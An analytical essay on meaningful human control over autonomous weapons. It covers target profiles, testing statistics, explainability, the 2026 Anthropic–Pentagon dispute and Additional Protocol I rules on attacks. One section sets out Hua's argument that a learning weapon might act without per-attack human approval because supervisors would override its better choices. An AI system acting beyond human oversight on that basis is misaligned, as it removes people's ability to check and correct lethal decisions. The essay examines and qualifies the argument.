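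Kwik's article does not settle how little awareness is enough. He cites an earlier article in which he and Tom van Engers argued that if opaque software leaves a commander with insufficient technical awareness, this alone rules out lawful use. That implies a minimum level of awareness that tighter limits cannot replace, but he leaves for later work the question of how much transparency the law requires. One peer reviewer of Kwik's article suggested that it might underestimate the "black box" aspect of artificial intelligence.

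Kwik also quotes a stronger claim, from a 2021 chapter that Roorda co-wrote, that a full capacity to decide on a weapon's use may "fully" compensate for an inability to understand its possible effects. This is true if the commander refuses to use the weapon. If she launches it, her earlier freedom to refuse does not limit what it may hit, and without some understanding of its effects she could not have known when to refuse. The claim is also hard to reconcile with Kwik's own sequence, in which awareness comes before the decision to use the weapon.

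### How deep the understanding must go

Some authors require much more than knowledge of how a weapon behaves. Elke Schwarz (2018), in *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, argues that people who make morally relevant decisions with artificial intelligence need to understand the system's data, where the data came from and the logic of its algorithms. She doubts that people can keep the necessary control over lethal autonomous weapons, partly because some calculations may be unintelligible even to the engineers.

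Most of the positions Kwik reviewed ask instead for knowledge of the weapon's capabilities and limitations. Campaigners also use this more practical language. The Stop Killer Robots coalition's *Statement on Box V*, delivered in Geneva in March 2026, describes users' "functional understanding" as a key component of meaningful human control.

To set limits, a commander usually needs functional understanding of the weapon. She has to know what triggers it, in which conditions it fails and whether it will stay inside its boundary. She would learn from a trial with herders' trucks whether they match the target profile, but she probably would not learn this from reading the software.

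Trials can mislead, however, if they do not resemble the conditions in which the weapon is used. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It gave good results until someone showed it a husky in the snow. A commander using a weapon with a similar fault would not need to study the software herself, but somebody would have to discover the fault and warn her.

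Tighter limits can reduce how deeply a user needs to understand the weapon. If she uses it only in conditions that closely match the trials, she can rely mostly on the trial results and needs less insight into why the weapon works. If she takes it from a desert to a snow-covered forest, it becomes important to know why it worked before. The claim that limits can replace some understanding is much easier to defend than the claim that they can replace all of it.

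### Knowledge spread across an organisation

In a modern air force, one person rarely knows everything relevant to a strike. Merel Ekelhof's *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, illustrates this with an F-16 pilot who attacks a military compound. The post comes from a research project that included interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners.

Before take-off the pilot receives a description of the target, its coordinates, an estimate of the expected civilian harm, recommended weapons, aim points and a weather forecast. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already examined and approved the target. The pilot does not gather intelligence about it or carry out a legal analysis herself. The night is cloudy with heavy rain, so she will probably never see the target compound. She flies to the area from which the bomb can reach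 it, a computer displays a suggested release time, and she presses the switch. The bomb then steers itself to the coordinates by satellite.

Ekelhof suggests that it may be better to ask how the military organisation as a whole secures meaningful human control than whether this pilot exercises it. She describes control as "distributed" among many people who act at different stages. Horowitz and Scharre similarly accept that an operator may rely on other people's decisions without having the complete picture, but add that this does not mean "blind trust".

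The case is a serious problem for any standard that expects the person using the weapon to understand everything. It applies only partly to autonomous weapons, because everyone in Ekelhof's chain was working on the same compound, so their separate findings fit together. With an autonomous weapon, nobody has chosen a specific object to attack. The analysts know about an area and the engineers know about a target profile, so somebody has to combine the two to see what the weapon might hit.

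Suppose the analysts know that refrigerated milk lorries use the valley road at dawn, and the engineers know that the heat from a refrigeration unit can trigger the weapon. The commander knows neither fact, launches at dawn and hits a milk lorry. Her organisation had enough knowledge to prevent the strike, but no individual in it could judge the attack.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven described a similar gap earlier in 2018. In their example, the programmers know the weapon's limits well but do not feel responsible for its use, because they leave that to the commanders. The commanders accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon, because they lack training or experience with it. An organisation has to divide up the detailed knowledge, and can do so safely, but someone with authority over the attack needs the conclusion drawn from all of it. In the milk lorry example, that could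 be as short as an instruction not to use this weapon on that road before eight.

### The tracing condition

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this concern into a condition of meaningful human control. They drew on the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who held that a person has the control needed for moral responsibility if the process behind the action responds to reasons and is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted both requirements to people who act through machines.

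Their "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Their "tracing" condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, its capabilities and possible effects. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

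Limits can help to satisfy tracking. The authors give the example of an automated car that cannot deal safely with cyclists and pedestrians, but never has to if planners give it a separate lane. Clearing civilians out of a valley does the same for a weapon that cannot recognise them. But neither limit provides the person whom tracing requires. If an officer launches a weapon into an empty valley believing that only its manufacturer is responsible for what it does, and the manufacturer believes that only the officer is, nobody satisfies the tracing condition, however low E is.

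Even if the valley is empty, it may matter that nobody satisfies tracing. The authors argue that tracing does more than identify someone to blame after harm occurs, because it also ensures that people in the chain are able and motivated to prevent harm. In the valley, such a person might notice that the herders have moved their animals early and that yesterday's limits are no longer safe. The authors are also concerned with fairness, since it is hard to justify blaming a commander who was in no position to understand what the weapon could do.

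They apply the condition to Roorda's argument. They agree with him that a commander can be in control without supervising each attack, but they doubt that following NATO's procedure is enough. Drawing on the former war-crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, they list what a general would have to assess before using such a weapon, including whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained. A general may have an official duty to assess all this and still be unable to do it.

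Tracing still demands less knowledge than it may seem to. A commander probably satisfies it if she knows that the weapon attacks anything warm inside the box, has good grounds to believe that only tanks are there, and accepts that she will answer for the result. So the condition lets her accept a shallower understanding in exchange for tighter limits, but it rules out using a weapon that no responsible person understands even to that extent. Applying the condition in practice is harder. *Meaningful human control* (2021), a later paper that builds on the two conditions, notes that the field still lacked a description of general properties to help developers apply them.

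### A loitering weapon

A loitering weapon is a harder case than a shell that searches for a few seconds. Such a weapon might circle an area of 10 square kilometres for up to five hours, carry a single warhead and dive at the first object that matches its target profile. If nobody can recall it, the attack cannot be called off after launch.

Suppose the profile describes a type of armoured vehicle. As in the earlier example, enemy vehicles appear at a rate of 0.2 per square kilometre per hour and the weapon recognises all of them. The first match ends the flight, so the outcome depends on whether an enemy vehicle or a misidentified civilian one appears first. The table gives the chance that the weapon strikes a protected object, assuming vehicles appear independently and at constant rates. The figures are illustrative.

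| Weapon and place | Enemy vehicles appear as expected | No enemy vehicles appear |
|---|---|---|
| Good recognition, few civilians (p = 0.05, r = 0.02) | 0.5% | 5% |
| Poor recognition, few civilians (p = 1, r = 0.02) | 9% | 63% |
| Good recognition, many civilians (p = 0.05, r = 1) | 20% | 92% |
| Poor recognition, many civilians (p = 1, r = 1) | 83% | Almost 100% |

The risk to civilians is much higher when no enemy vehicles appear, because the weapon keeps searching until something matches or its time runs out. The commander therefore needs to know where the enemy is as well as where civilians are. If she is wrong about both, and the area contains many civilians and no enemy vehicles, even a weapon that mistakes only one lookalike in twenty for a target will very probably hit a civilian within five hours.

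Tighter limits would reduce these risks. If she confined the weapon to one square kilometre for half an hour, the risk with poor recognition and few civilians would fall to about 1 per cent, whether or not enemy vehicles appeared. But the weapon would then seldom find an enemy vehicle. To be useful, it needs a large area or a long time, and she then has to forecast who will be on the roads for the next five hours. She can seldom do that with confidence in an inhabited area, so limits loose enough to keep this weapon useful there cannot replace understanding of the environment.

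The result is different if the profile is the radar signal of a particular air-defence system. Israel's Harpy, for example, searches for radar signals. Few civilian objects emit anything similar, so r stays close to zero however many lorries pass. With the target limited in this way, the commander can allow a larger area and a longer search without greatly increasing the risk of mistaken identity, and she does not need to know how the receiver processes the signal.

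She does need to know whether a nearby airport, a civilian ship or a neighbouring army uses a similar radar. She also needs to know what the weapon does if the enemy switches off the radar during the dive, and where it comes down if it finds nothing. The awareness Kwik requires includes enemy countermeasures, which are a particular concern here because an enemy who knows the profile could place a decoy transmitter beside a clinic.

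The weapon might then hit the transmitter it was looking for and also kill patients in the building next to it. E does not count those deaths. The danger is small over open sea, but in a city the commander would have to know what stands beside every place where a transmitter could be. A more precise target profile would not give her that information.

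## Why predictability and understanding can come apart

A weapon that dives at a decoy transmitter beside a clinic behaves predictably, but a user who does not know about the clinic cannot predict its effects.

Predictability and understanding are easy to confuse with reliability and with explainability, which is how well someone can say why a system produced a particular output. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on military AI, lists explainability, understandability, predictability and reliability among the dimensions of transparency. Readers may infer from that grouping that a weapon with one of these properties will tend to have the others.

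*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for UNIDIR, distinguishes predictability from understandability. A system is predictable if it does what people expect, and understandable if people can follow why it behaves as it does. UNIDIR's press release for the study, *Mystery Machines* (2020), acknowledged that the debate used both words ambiguously. The table gives simplified examples of how the two properties combine.

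| Example | Behaviour predictable? | Effects predictable? | Reliable? | Explainable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine on a footpath | Yes | No | Mostly | Yes |
| Shell whose fuze fails one time in ten, fired at an isolated bunker | On average | On average | No | Yes |
| Image classifier in conditions like its tests | On average | Depends on the surroundings | Yes | No |
| The same classifier in new conditions | No | No | Unknown | No |
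| Weapon that keeps learning during use | No | No | Unknown | Usually not |

Suppose that, on average, somebody steps on a particular spot once every ten years. A landmine that stays live there for 30 years has about a 95 per cent chance of exploding under a person, but the soldiers who laid it cannot say in which year. Studying the mine's mechanism further would not help them, because they lack knowledge of the people who will use the path.

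The shell is unreliable, but gunners who know its failure rate can plan for it by firing more. A system can also be predictably wrong. The classifier that identified wolves by the snow in the photograph was useless as a wolf detector, but anyone who knew this could have predicted which photographs it would get wrong.

An image classifier uses a neural network, a set of calculations whose numerical settings come from training examples, to turn the pixels of a photograph into a label. The computer scientist Jason Yosinski, quoted in the science magazine Nautilus, said that to have some understanding of one such network, a person would need some understanding of its 60 million numbers. But if a network labels 9,900 of 10,000 representative desert photographs correctly, its user can expect about 1 per cent errors on similar photographs, even if she can't explain any of the errors and doesn't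 know which vehicles it will get wrong.

Some computer scientists think the word "inscrutable" overstates how hard software is to understand. Kroll argues in *The fallacy of inscrutability* that people can always understand software at a higher level, through its design and goals and through its inputs, outputs and outcomes. On this view, the user of the desert classifier understands it fairly well.

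In the Article 36 podcast *Predictability & understanding technology*, Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021) expect a user to be able to explain which external conditions will trigger the weapon. If engineers have trained it on pictures of tanks without learning which features it relies on, the user can say only that it attacks whatever it classifies as a tank, which does little to help her predict false alarms. Its outputs are known only for the inputs somebody has tried, so a great deal depends on the tests.

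### What testing can prove

Suppose that engineers run n independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. With 300 trials and no failures, the bound is about 1 per cent. The true rate may be much lower, but a weapon that failed 1 per cent of the time would pass all 300 trials only about one time in twenty.

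Tightening the bound on the failure rate from 1 to 0.1 per cent raises the number of trials needed without a failure from 300 to 3,000. A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound from 1 to about 1.6 per cent, and engineers would need roughly 470 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1 per cent.

They also need the right kind of trial. In the earlier model of wrongful attacks, p was the chance that a weapon mistakes a civilian lookalike for a target. Supporting p = 0.05 would take about 60 error-free encounters with lookalikes. Successful attacks on real tanks would not count towards the 60.

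The bound also holds only for the conditions that the trials sampled. Three hundred clean trials in a desert in daylight provide no statistical bound for a snow-covered forest. If a weapon has to work in ten distinct conditions, establishing the same 1 per cent bound in each takes about 3,000 clean trials in total. If engineers spread 300 trials evenly over the ten conditions, each gets 30 and the bound in each is about 10 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that all ten 1 per cent bounds hold at once, they would need about 530 clean trials per condition.

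The number of trials also multiplies when conditions are combined. Five kinds of weather, four kinds of terrain and three times of day make 60 combinations, which require 18,000 trials at 300 each. A commander who will use the weapon only over desert, in clear weather and at midday needs 300 trials. Narrow limits on use therefore greatly reduce the testing needed to establish predictability.

Understanding how a weapon works can reduce the testing needed to predict its behavior. If engineers know that a sensor measures only heat, and that thin cloud barely changes the reading, they can combine the results of trials under clear and thinly clouded skies. With an opaque classifier, they cannot be sure which differences in conditions matter, so they may have to test equivalent conditions separately, or may combine results from conditions that affect the classifier differently.

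All of this assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the weapon's actual use. Three hundred photographs of the same lorry are closer to one trial than to 300. Conditions in combat are not random either, because an enemy who finds a camouflage pattern that defeats the weapon will use it on every vehicle.

The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) warns that autonomous machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in identical ways, possibly at the same time across a whole force. Suppose an army has 100 weapons, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, one weapon fails per day on average. If a rare angle of sunlight causes them, all 100 may fail on one day in a hundred. The average is the same, but a commander who planned for one failure a day would be badly unprepared for losing all 100 at once.

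Testers can run thousands of simulated trials at little cost. The 2025 guidebook on testing autonomous systems from the US Department of Defense (DoD) recommends using simulation extensively, together with live tests and adversarial tests, in which testers try to make the system fail. But a simulated trial samples only the conditions that programmers thought to include. If a system completes 30,000 simulated trials without a failure, testers can put a tight upper bound on its failure rate in the simulator, but it is much less certain that this bound holds on a battlefield.

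### Failures that designers did not expect

Armed forces rarely publish information about their weapons' failures, so Mary Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, studied self-driving cars instead. These cars use similar machine vision, and their operators must report crashes to a US federal regulator. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026) sorts California crashes from 2023 into four types.

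| Type of crash | Share | Did designers anticipate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Possible false detection: the car brakes for something that is not there and another vehicle hits it from behind | 50% | No |
| The car handles another road user's unexpected action badly | 33% | No |
| Missed detection | 10% | Yes |
| Bad plan despite correct sensing | 7% | Yes |

By this count, 83 per cent of the crashes were of types that emerged only once the cars were on public roads.

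The percentages are shares of crashes, so they do not show how often the cars fail per mile. Cummings is concerned that half of the crashes involve another vehicle hitting the car from behind, compared with about 30 per cent of crashes among human drivers. A higher share does not necessarily mean that the cars are hit from behind more often, because a car that avoided every other kind of crash would have a share of 100 per cent. Cummings also partly infers the cause, which is why she calls the false detections "possible". Her figures are better evidence about testing, since they indicate that the designers' list of likely failures left out the two largest types.

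In late 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a self-driving car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car detected her and braked, but struck her, and she fell underneath. It had no sensors there, and its software kept no record that she was under the car. It then pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Pedestrians, collisions and pulling over are ordinary things to test, but the designers had evidently not prepared the car for this sequence.

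A weapon's recognition software could fail in similar ways, although there is no reason to expect the same percentages. Weapons are in some respects a harder case than cars, because a new weapon may have hardly any record of real use and enemy forces will constantly try to fool it. Cars build up long records on roads that engineers can map, and few people try to fool them.

Holland Michel argues in *Known Unknowns* (2021) that autonomous systems will inevitably have some failures that nobody can anticipate. The crash figures fit this claim well, though a failure is no longer unforeseeable once someone has seen it and added it to the tests. Cummings therefore wants governments to invest in physical test ranges and warns against relying on simulation alone. She does not favour banning AI in weapons, because the same technology has many civilian uses.

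### Whether explainability costs performance

If people can predict a system they cannot explain, an army may be tempted to give up explanation for accuracy. David Gunning, a programme manager at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, once charted this trade-off. According to Nautilus, his chart placed deep neural networks at the least understandable end and decision trees and rule-based systems at the other.

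Requiring explainability rules out some models that engineers might otherwise choose. The best model left can't be better than the best from the full set, but it may be just as good. A sensor-fuzed shell measures an object's height, width and heat, and a few thresholds may handle those three numbers about as well as a neural network would. But nobody has written rules for classifying photographs from raw pixels that perform as well as trained networks. The size of any trade-off between explainability and performance therefore probably depends on the task.

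In Cummings's 2026 account, by contrast, a lack of explanation appears to be holding performance back. Nobody knows what causes the false detections, although shadows and a low sun are suspected, and she reports no known way of preventing them. Engineers who could see why a car brakes for nothing would have a much better chance of fixing it. This single case doesn't compare an opaque system with a transparent one, so it cannot show that the trade-off is absent in general. But it suggests that the model that is most accurate when tested may not be the one that engineers can improve most over years of use.

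*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes a different trade-off, between how well a system performs and how well people can anticipate its performance, and argues that predictability should come first. A commander might agree. Suppose two classifiers are tested on 1,000 images, 100 of which show fog. Classifier A makes ten errors with no pattern, while Classifier B makes 30, all in fog. A is more accurate overall, but a commander who keeps the weapon out of fog can expect about nine errors from A in the other 900 images and none from B.

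Engineers can also leave the model opaque and add software that produces explanations. DARPA has funded research on this, but Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, points out that the explanations are usually simplified, so they may leave out something vital, and that people need time to read them. An operator with ten seconds might receive an explanation that she can follow but that omits the real cause of the decision.

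Engineers have weeks to examine a test, so they can study how the software works even if no explanation would be fast enough to use during an attack. The DoD guidebook recommends several methods, including "cognitive instrumentation", which means recording what goes on inside the software during a trial. This can help engineers find a fault like relying on the snow in the wolf photographs and warn users about it.

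### Learning during use

Engineers usually train a recogniser, fix its settings and then test it. If it continues to learn after activation, its settings change, and the test results apply to an earlier version. For example, a weapon that updates itself after every flight may have passed 300 trials before its first flight, but it makes its second flight with untested software.

Engineers could limit how much the settings can change. They could also test the learning process as a whole, but each trial would have to cover an entire period of learning, so 300 trials would cost far more than 300 attempts to recognise a lorry. Minor and colleagues reject weapons that change their target profiles after activation, because no user could describe such a profile before the attack.

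Shin-Shin Hua, a lawyer, accepts that weapons which learn in use would be hard to predict beforehand and hard to explain afterwards, but she argues that they might comply with humanitarian law better if no person had to approve each attack. Her argument starts from the duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians. If the purpose of that duty is to reduce harm, human approval is valuable only when it reduces harm. A learning weapon might analyse far more intelligence than people can, and faster. A supervisor who could not follow its reasoning would contribute little and might override a good decision because it looked odd.

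Hua bases her example on AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It became stronger than any human player and found moves that experts had not considered. She imagines a similar weapon that plans to strike target X, causing ten civilian casualties, until a supervisor switches to target Y because it resembles a familiar lawful case. As printed, the example has Y causing fewer than ten casualties, which would make the supervisor right, but the argument requires Y to cause more. With that correction it is valid, because overriding a system that chooses better than its supervisor will tend to increase the harm.

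It is hard to establish that the weapon chooses better. AlphaGo Zero played millions of games under exact rules, and every game ended with a clear result. A weapon receives no comparable score, because investigators may take months to find out whether the people it killed were civilians, and sometimes they never find out.

AlphaGo Zero also did its learning before it played its matches. It was trained by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that engineers can stop before anyone uses the system. Hua's example therefore supports the idea that machines may come to make better decisions than people, but it gives little reason to let a weapon keep learning in combat, where the learning would invalidate its test results.

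*Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* argues for comparing people who use autonomous weapons with people who use conventional ones, rather than comparing a machine directly with a person on the same task. A machine may be better than a soldier at recognising tanks in photographs, but its users may send it to places where they would never have sent the soldier.

### Schuller's test and the replies

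Hua builds on a 2017 article by Alan Schuller, who proposed judging these weapons by "reasonable predictability". As Hua reports the test, a person may use an autonomous weapon if it is reasonably predictable that the weapon will comply with humanitarian law. Once the user is satisfied of this, nobody needs to approve individual attacks. Programming alone can provide lawful control, and people need to be able to predict only the behaviour that matters for compliance. For example, the weapon might take an unforeseen route, provided it attacked only lawful targets. Schuller adds that people may never delegate lethal decisions so completely that they can no longer ensure that the weapon meets the standard.

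The test is whether people can reasonably predict that a weapon will strike only lawful targets, even if they can't explain how it works. A landmine on a village path would fail because nobody can reasonably predict that its victims will be lawful targets, although people understand how the mine works. A weapon with an opaque classifier could pass in an empty desert if engineers had tested it thoroughly there. A weapon that learned during use would be less likely to pass, but it might if fixed limits kept every possible strike lawful whatever it learned.

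Schuller requires reasonable predictability. He considers near-certainty unattainable in war, and he rejects any weaker standard because operators could then blame violations on malfunctioning computers. The word "reasonable" doesn't set an error rate, and any figure would have to depend on the place. An error rate of 1 per cent per lookalike may be acceptable where one lookalike passes in a week but intolerable where a hundred pass in an hour.

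Hua argues that the test considers how the weapon interacts with the battlefield but overlooks how it interacts with its operator, who may trust it too much or override it when it is right. She would therefore have different operators take part in the trials for each battlefield scenario. She also considers the standard too low. She argues that the law should require engineers, wherever feasible, to program a weapon to choose the course of action most likely to be lawful, with reasonable predictability as the minimum. She expects this to cost very little, but the weapon would have to estimate civilian harm accurately, which is a large part of the original problem.

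Peter Margulies takes a position between Schuller's and the campaigners'. As Hua describes it, his standard would require the weapon to prompt human review in riskier settings, such as towns, and would let people override it at any time. He does not think the law requires anyone to intervene when the weapon can do the job at least as well as a person could. He regards whether human input protects civilians or adds to the risk as an empirical question. He is right, and the answer could differ between a missile-defence gun and a weapon searching a town.

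Minor and colleagues do not address Schuller, but their position conflicts with his. They argue that a user who cannot sufficiently understand a system cannot sufficiently predict it, and so cannot make sound legal judgements about using it. This is too strong as a general claim about prediction, because test results can support a good forecast of an opaque system's average behaviour. The argument is much more convincing when conditions change. A user who knows that her classifier relies on the outline of a gun barrel will worry when she sees lorries carrying long pipes, but a user who knows only that it passed 300 trials has no particular reason to notice them.

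It is still legally unsettled whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome. Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), a post written after a US Cyber Command legal conference, opens with this question. Schuller's test implies that such a process can count as discriminating if the evidence of lawful behaviour is good enough. Article 36 would rule out many such processes as a basis for target profiles.

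### Frontier models and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the US government and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had a public dispute over the reliability of AI in weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to remove two restrictions from its contracts, on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the company's reasons on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He also doubted that such weapons could exercise the judgement of trained soldiers without proper oversight. He thought that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, so he did not object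 to them in principle. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make the systems more reliable, but the department had not accepted.

Amodei's statement contains no test results, so outsiders cannot tell from it how often the models fail or at which tasks. The judgement is more credible because Anthropic knows its own models well and risked government business by stating it. Cummings also considers generative AI unsuitable for weapons and cites a best accuracy of 53 per cent on spatial reasoning tasks, but that figure comes from the GPT-4 generation of models and is weak evidence about current ones. Amodei's judgement is likewise limited to the models of early 2026.

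Before Amodei's statement, the Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell had denied wanting to use AI for autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to *Dario Amodei says he ‘cannot in good conscience’ bow to Pentagon’s demands* (Toropin and O'Brien, 2026). If that was true, the restriction on weapons would have constrained the department little. Parnell still insisted that no company would dictate how the department made operational decisions.

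In March Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, argued that the acceptable degree of autonomy depends on the risk. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports two of his examples. In one, the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, and an autonomous interceptor attacks the missile in space. In the other, a laser shoots down drones approaching a base where soldiers are asleep. Michael said that Anthropic offered exceptions for cases like the missile, but that he wanted general permission because he could not foresee every use over the next 20 years. Anthropic disputes parts of his account.

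Michael's examples are strong because their contexts are narrow. Few civilians are at risk in space, so a weapon there can make more recognition errors before it harms anyone. Engineers can test a laser by flying hundreds of drones at it, including models of the civilian aircraft that use the area, but the interceptor would depend much more on simulation because they can't stage hundreds of realistic hypersonic attacks. Neither example supports permitting every lawful use, because that would include places with many civilians and few test results.

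The department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which excluded it from defence contracts. In August a federal judge in California struck down a parallel designation under another law, but in September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's decision. The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic* reports that the majority cited the danger of models "shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* adds that the judges thought it reasonable to worry that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage", because Anthropic could build its restrictions into the model.

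Both sides were thus worried about a model that does not behave as its user expects. Amodei warned about a weapon that attacks the wrong thing, while the court was concerned about one that does not attack. Confining a weapon to an empty area reduces the harm from a wrongful attack, but it does not protect the soldiers asleep at the base if the laser fails to fire.

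## What the law requires people to judge, and when

Trials and narrow limits on a weapon's use can help a commander forecast what it will do. Whether a forecast made before launch satisfies the law depends mainly on a few provisions of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. These provisions leave several questions open for a weapon that may find its target hours after someone activates it.

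| Provision | Rule | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Article 49(1) | Defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence" | When does an attack by an autonomous weapon begin, and when does a second one start? |
| Article 51(4) | Bans attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective, and the use of means that nobody can direct at one or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires | Is "any tank in this valley" specific enough? |
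| Article 57(2)(a) | People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that minimise civilian harm, and refrain if they expect excessive harm | Can they verify a type of target in advance, instead of a particular object? |
| Article 57(2)(b) | Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that civilian harm would be excessive | Must they be able to watch the weapon and stop it? |

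The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Turkey are among the states that have not joined the protocol. Customary law, which comes from what states do and accept as binding, still binds them, and the ICRC cites customary counterparts for the bans and duties in the table. The counterparts sometimes differ from the protocol, as when it is doubtful whether an object is civilian. The protocol requires attackers to presume that it is, while the customary rule, as the ICRC describes it, requires them to assess whether there are enough signs to justify an attack. An engineer deciding how closely an object must match the target profile before the weapon fires would want to know which rule applies.

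### A minimum of understanding

A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if people cannot use it lawfully in its normal or expected circumstances. A commander can also use an otherwise lawful weapon indiscriminately. In the ICRC's view, she does so if she activates a weapon meant to strike troop carriers where she could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it, or if she doesn't know what else could trigger it in those circumstances.

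On this reading, Article 51(4) requires a minimum of understanding, however tightly the weapon's use is limited. The minimum can be low. A commander meets it if she assumes that any vehicle in an uninhabited desert could trigger the weapon, but not if she has never considered what could trigger it, even when she happens to choose an empty place.

The ICRC asks for more than this, in effect a functional understanding of the weapon. It says users should understand the weapon's sensors, its target profile, its possible malfunctions and the ways an enemy might deceive it. It compares this with guided bombs, whose users need to know whether the bomb relies on satellite signals or a laser, because an enemy can fake the signals or block the laser with smoke.

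The ICRC also wants users to be able to explain a weapon's effects, but this requirement is harder to find in the treaty. Article 51(4) concerns whether people can direct a weapon and limit its effects. That implies some ability to predict the effects, because people cannot reliably limit effects they do not foresee. It implies an ability to explain the effects only where people could not soundly predict them without it.

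People have to make some of these judgements years before an attack. Article 36 of the protocol requires states to review the legality of new weapons. The ICRC argues that states need a new review if learning software changes how a weapon selects or engages targets. For a weapon that learns in flight, this could require a review between one strike and the next, which no lawyer could carry out.

### How much counts as one attack

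People have to apply most of these rules to each attack, so how often they have to judge depends on what counts as one attack. Suppose a commander activates a weapon over 500 square kilometres for two days, and it makes 40 strikes. A single judgement may cover all 40 if the whole operation is one attack, but people have to judge 40 times if each strike is a separate attack.

Article 36 (2016) reasoned that machines carry out a process rather than apply the law, so a person has to assess whether using that process is lawful. The people who plan or decide on an attack must direct it at a specific military objective, and whether an object qualifies depends on the advantage that destroying it offers in the circumstances at the time. Article 36 concluded that a machine may not go from one attack to the next without a new human judgement, which is why the phrase "meaningful human control over individual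 attacks" refers to attacks. The argument would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake in recognising targets.

Article 36 accepts that one attack may include several strikes on several objects. It worries that autonomous weapons will encourage armed forces to broaden the term "attack" until it covers a whole campaign. A commander could then approve an operation for its overall result, even if some of its strikes would be unlawful on their own.

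For example, a commander might expect a weapon to make ten strikes. Nine would each destroy a tank in open country without harming civilians, and the tenth would destroy a supply truck beside a farmhouse and kill five civilians. She will probably find the harm excessive if she judges the tenth strike separately, but may find it acceptable if she judges all ten together, because she would then weigh the five deaths against the destruction of nine tanks and a truck.

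Pooling would make no difference if all the strikes were alike, because harm and advantage would rise in proportion. When the strikes differ, the military advantage of some can offset the civilian harm of others. The duty to minimise civilian harm would still require the commander to spare the truck if she could. But she does not choose an autonomous weapon's individual targets, so she could spare it only by changing the target profile, the area or the timing.

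It is much harder to say where one attack ends. Roff and Moyes, who also argue that people should judge each attack separately, concede that nobody has defined the limits of an individual attack in practical terms. They place attacks at the tactical level, where commanders plan particular engagements, but do not say how close together the targets must be or how long an attack may last.

The number of strikes does not determine the number of attacks. The 640 warheads used near Kirkuk were meant for one enemy force on one ridge and finished operating within minutes, so most people would call their use one attack. If a weapon hits one lorry at noon and another 20 kilometres away at four o'clock, most would probably call that two attacks.

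One workable test would be whether the same information still supports every strike. This would fit Article 36's point that people can assess risks to civilians more accurately over a smaller area and a shorter time. The protocol already has a narrower rule of this kind in Article 51(5), which forbids bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town or village as a single objective. The ICRC notes that a 1996 CCW protocol extends the ban to mines. But the rule applies only where civilians are concentrated, so it would not stop an army from treating a whole province of farmland as the site of one attack.

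A new treaty could set such limits directly. Article 36 (2024) called for a treaty that combines bans with positive obligations to secure meaningful human control "in the use of force". This phrase is broader than the one Article 36 originally used.

### When an attack begins

The ICRC considers each engagement of a particular person or object a separate attack, which begins when a person activates the weapon. It supports this view with the 1996 mines protocol, which applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment soldiers lay a mine. The United States has joined that protocol.

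This approach makes it difficult to assess several strikes together. The United States, Britain, France and several other countries hold that people should assess the military advantage of an attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this for a finite event with related parts, such as loitering weapons destroying radars during a coordinated attack on an air-defence system, but ten unrelated strikes in a valley would need ten separate assessments.

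A weapon with ten warheads could make ten lawful attacks after one activation if strict limits had allowed the user to establish that every strike it might make would be lawful. The user would make all ten judgements before activation, so the ICRC does not require the new judgement between attacks that Article 36 wants.

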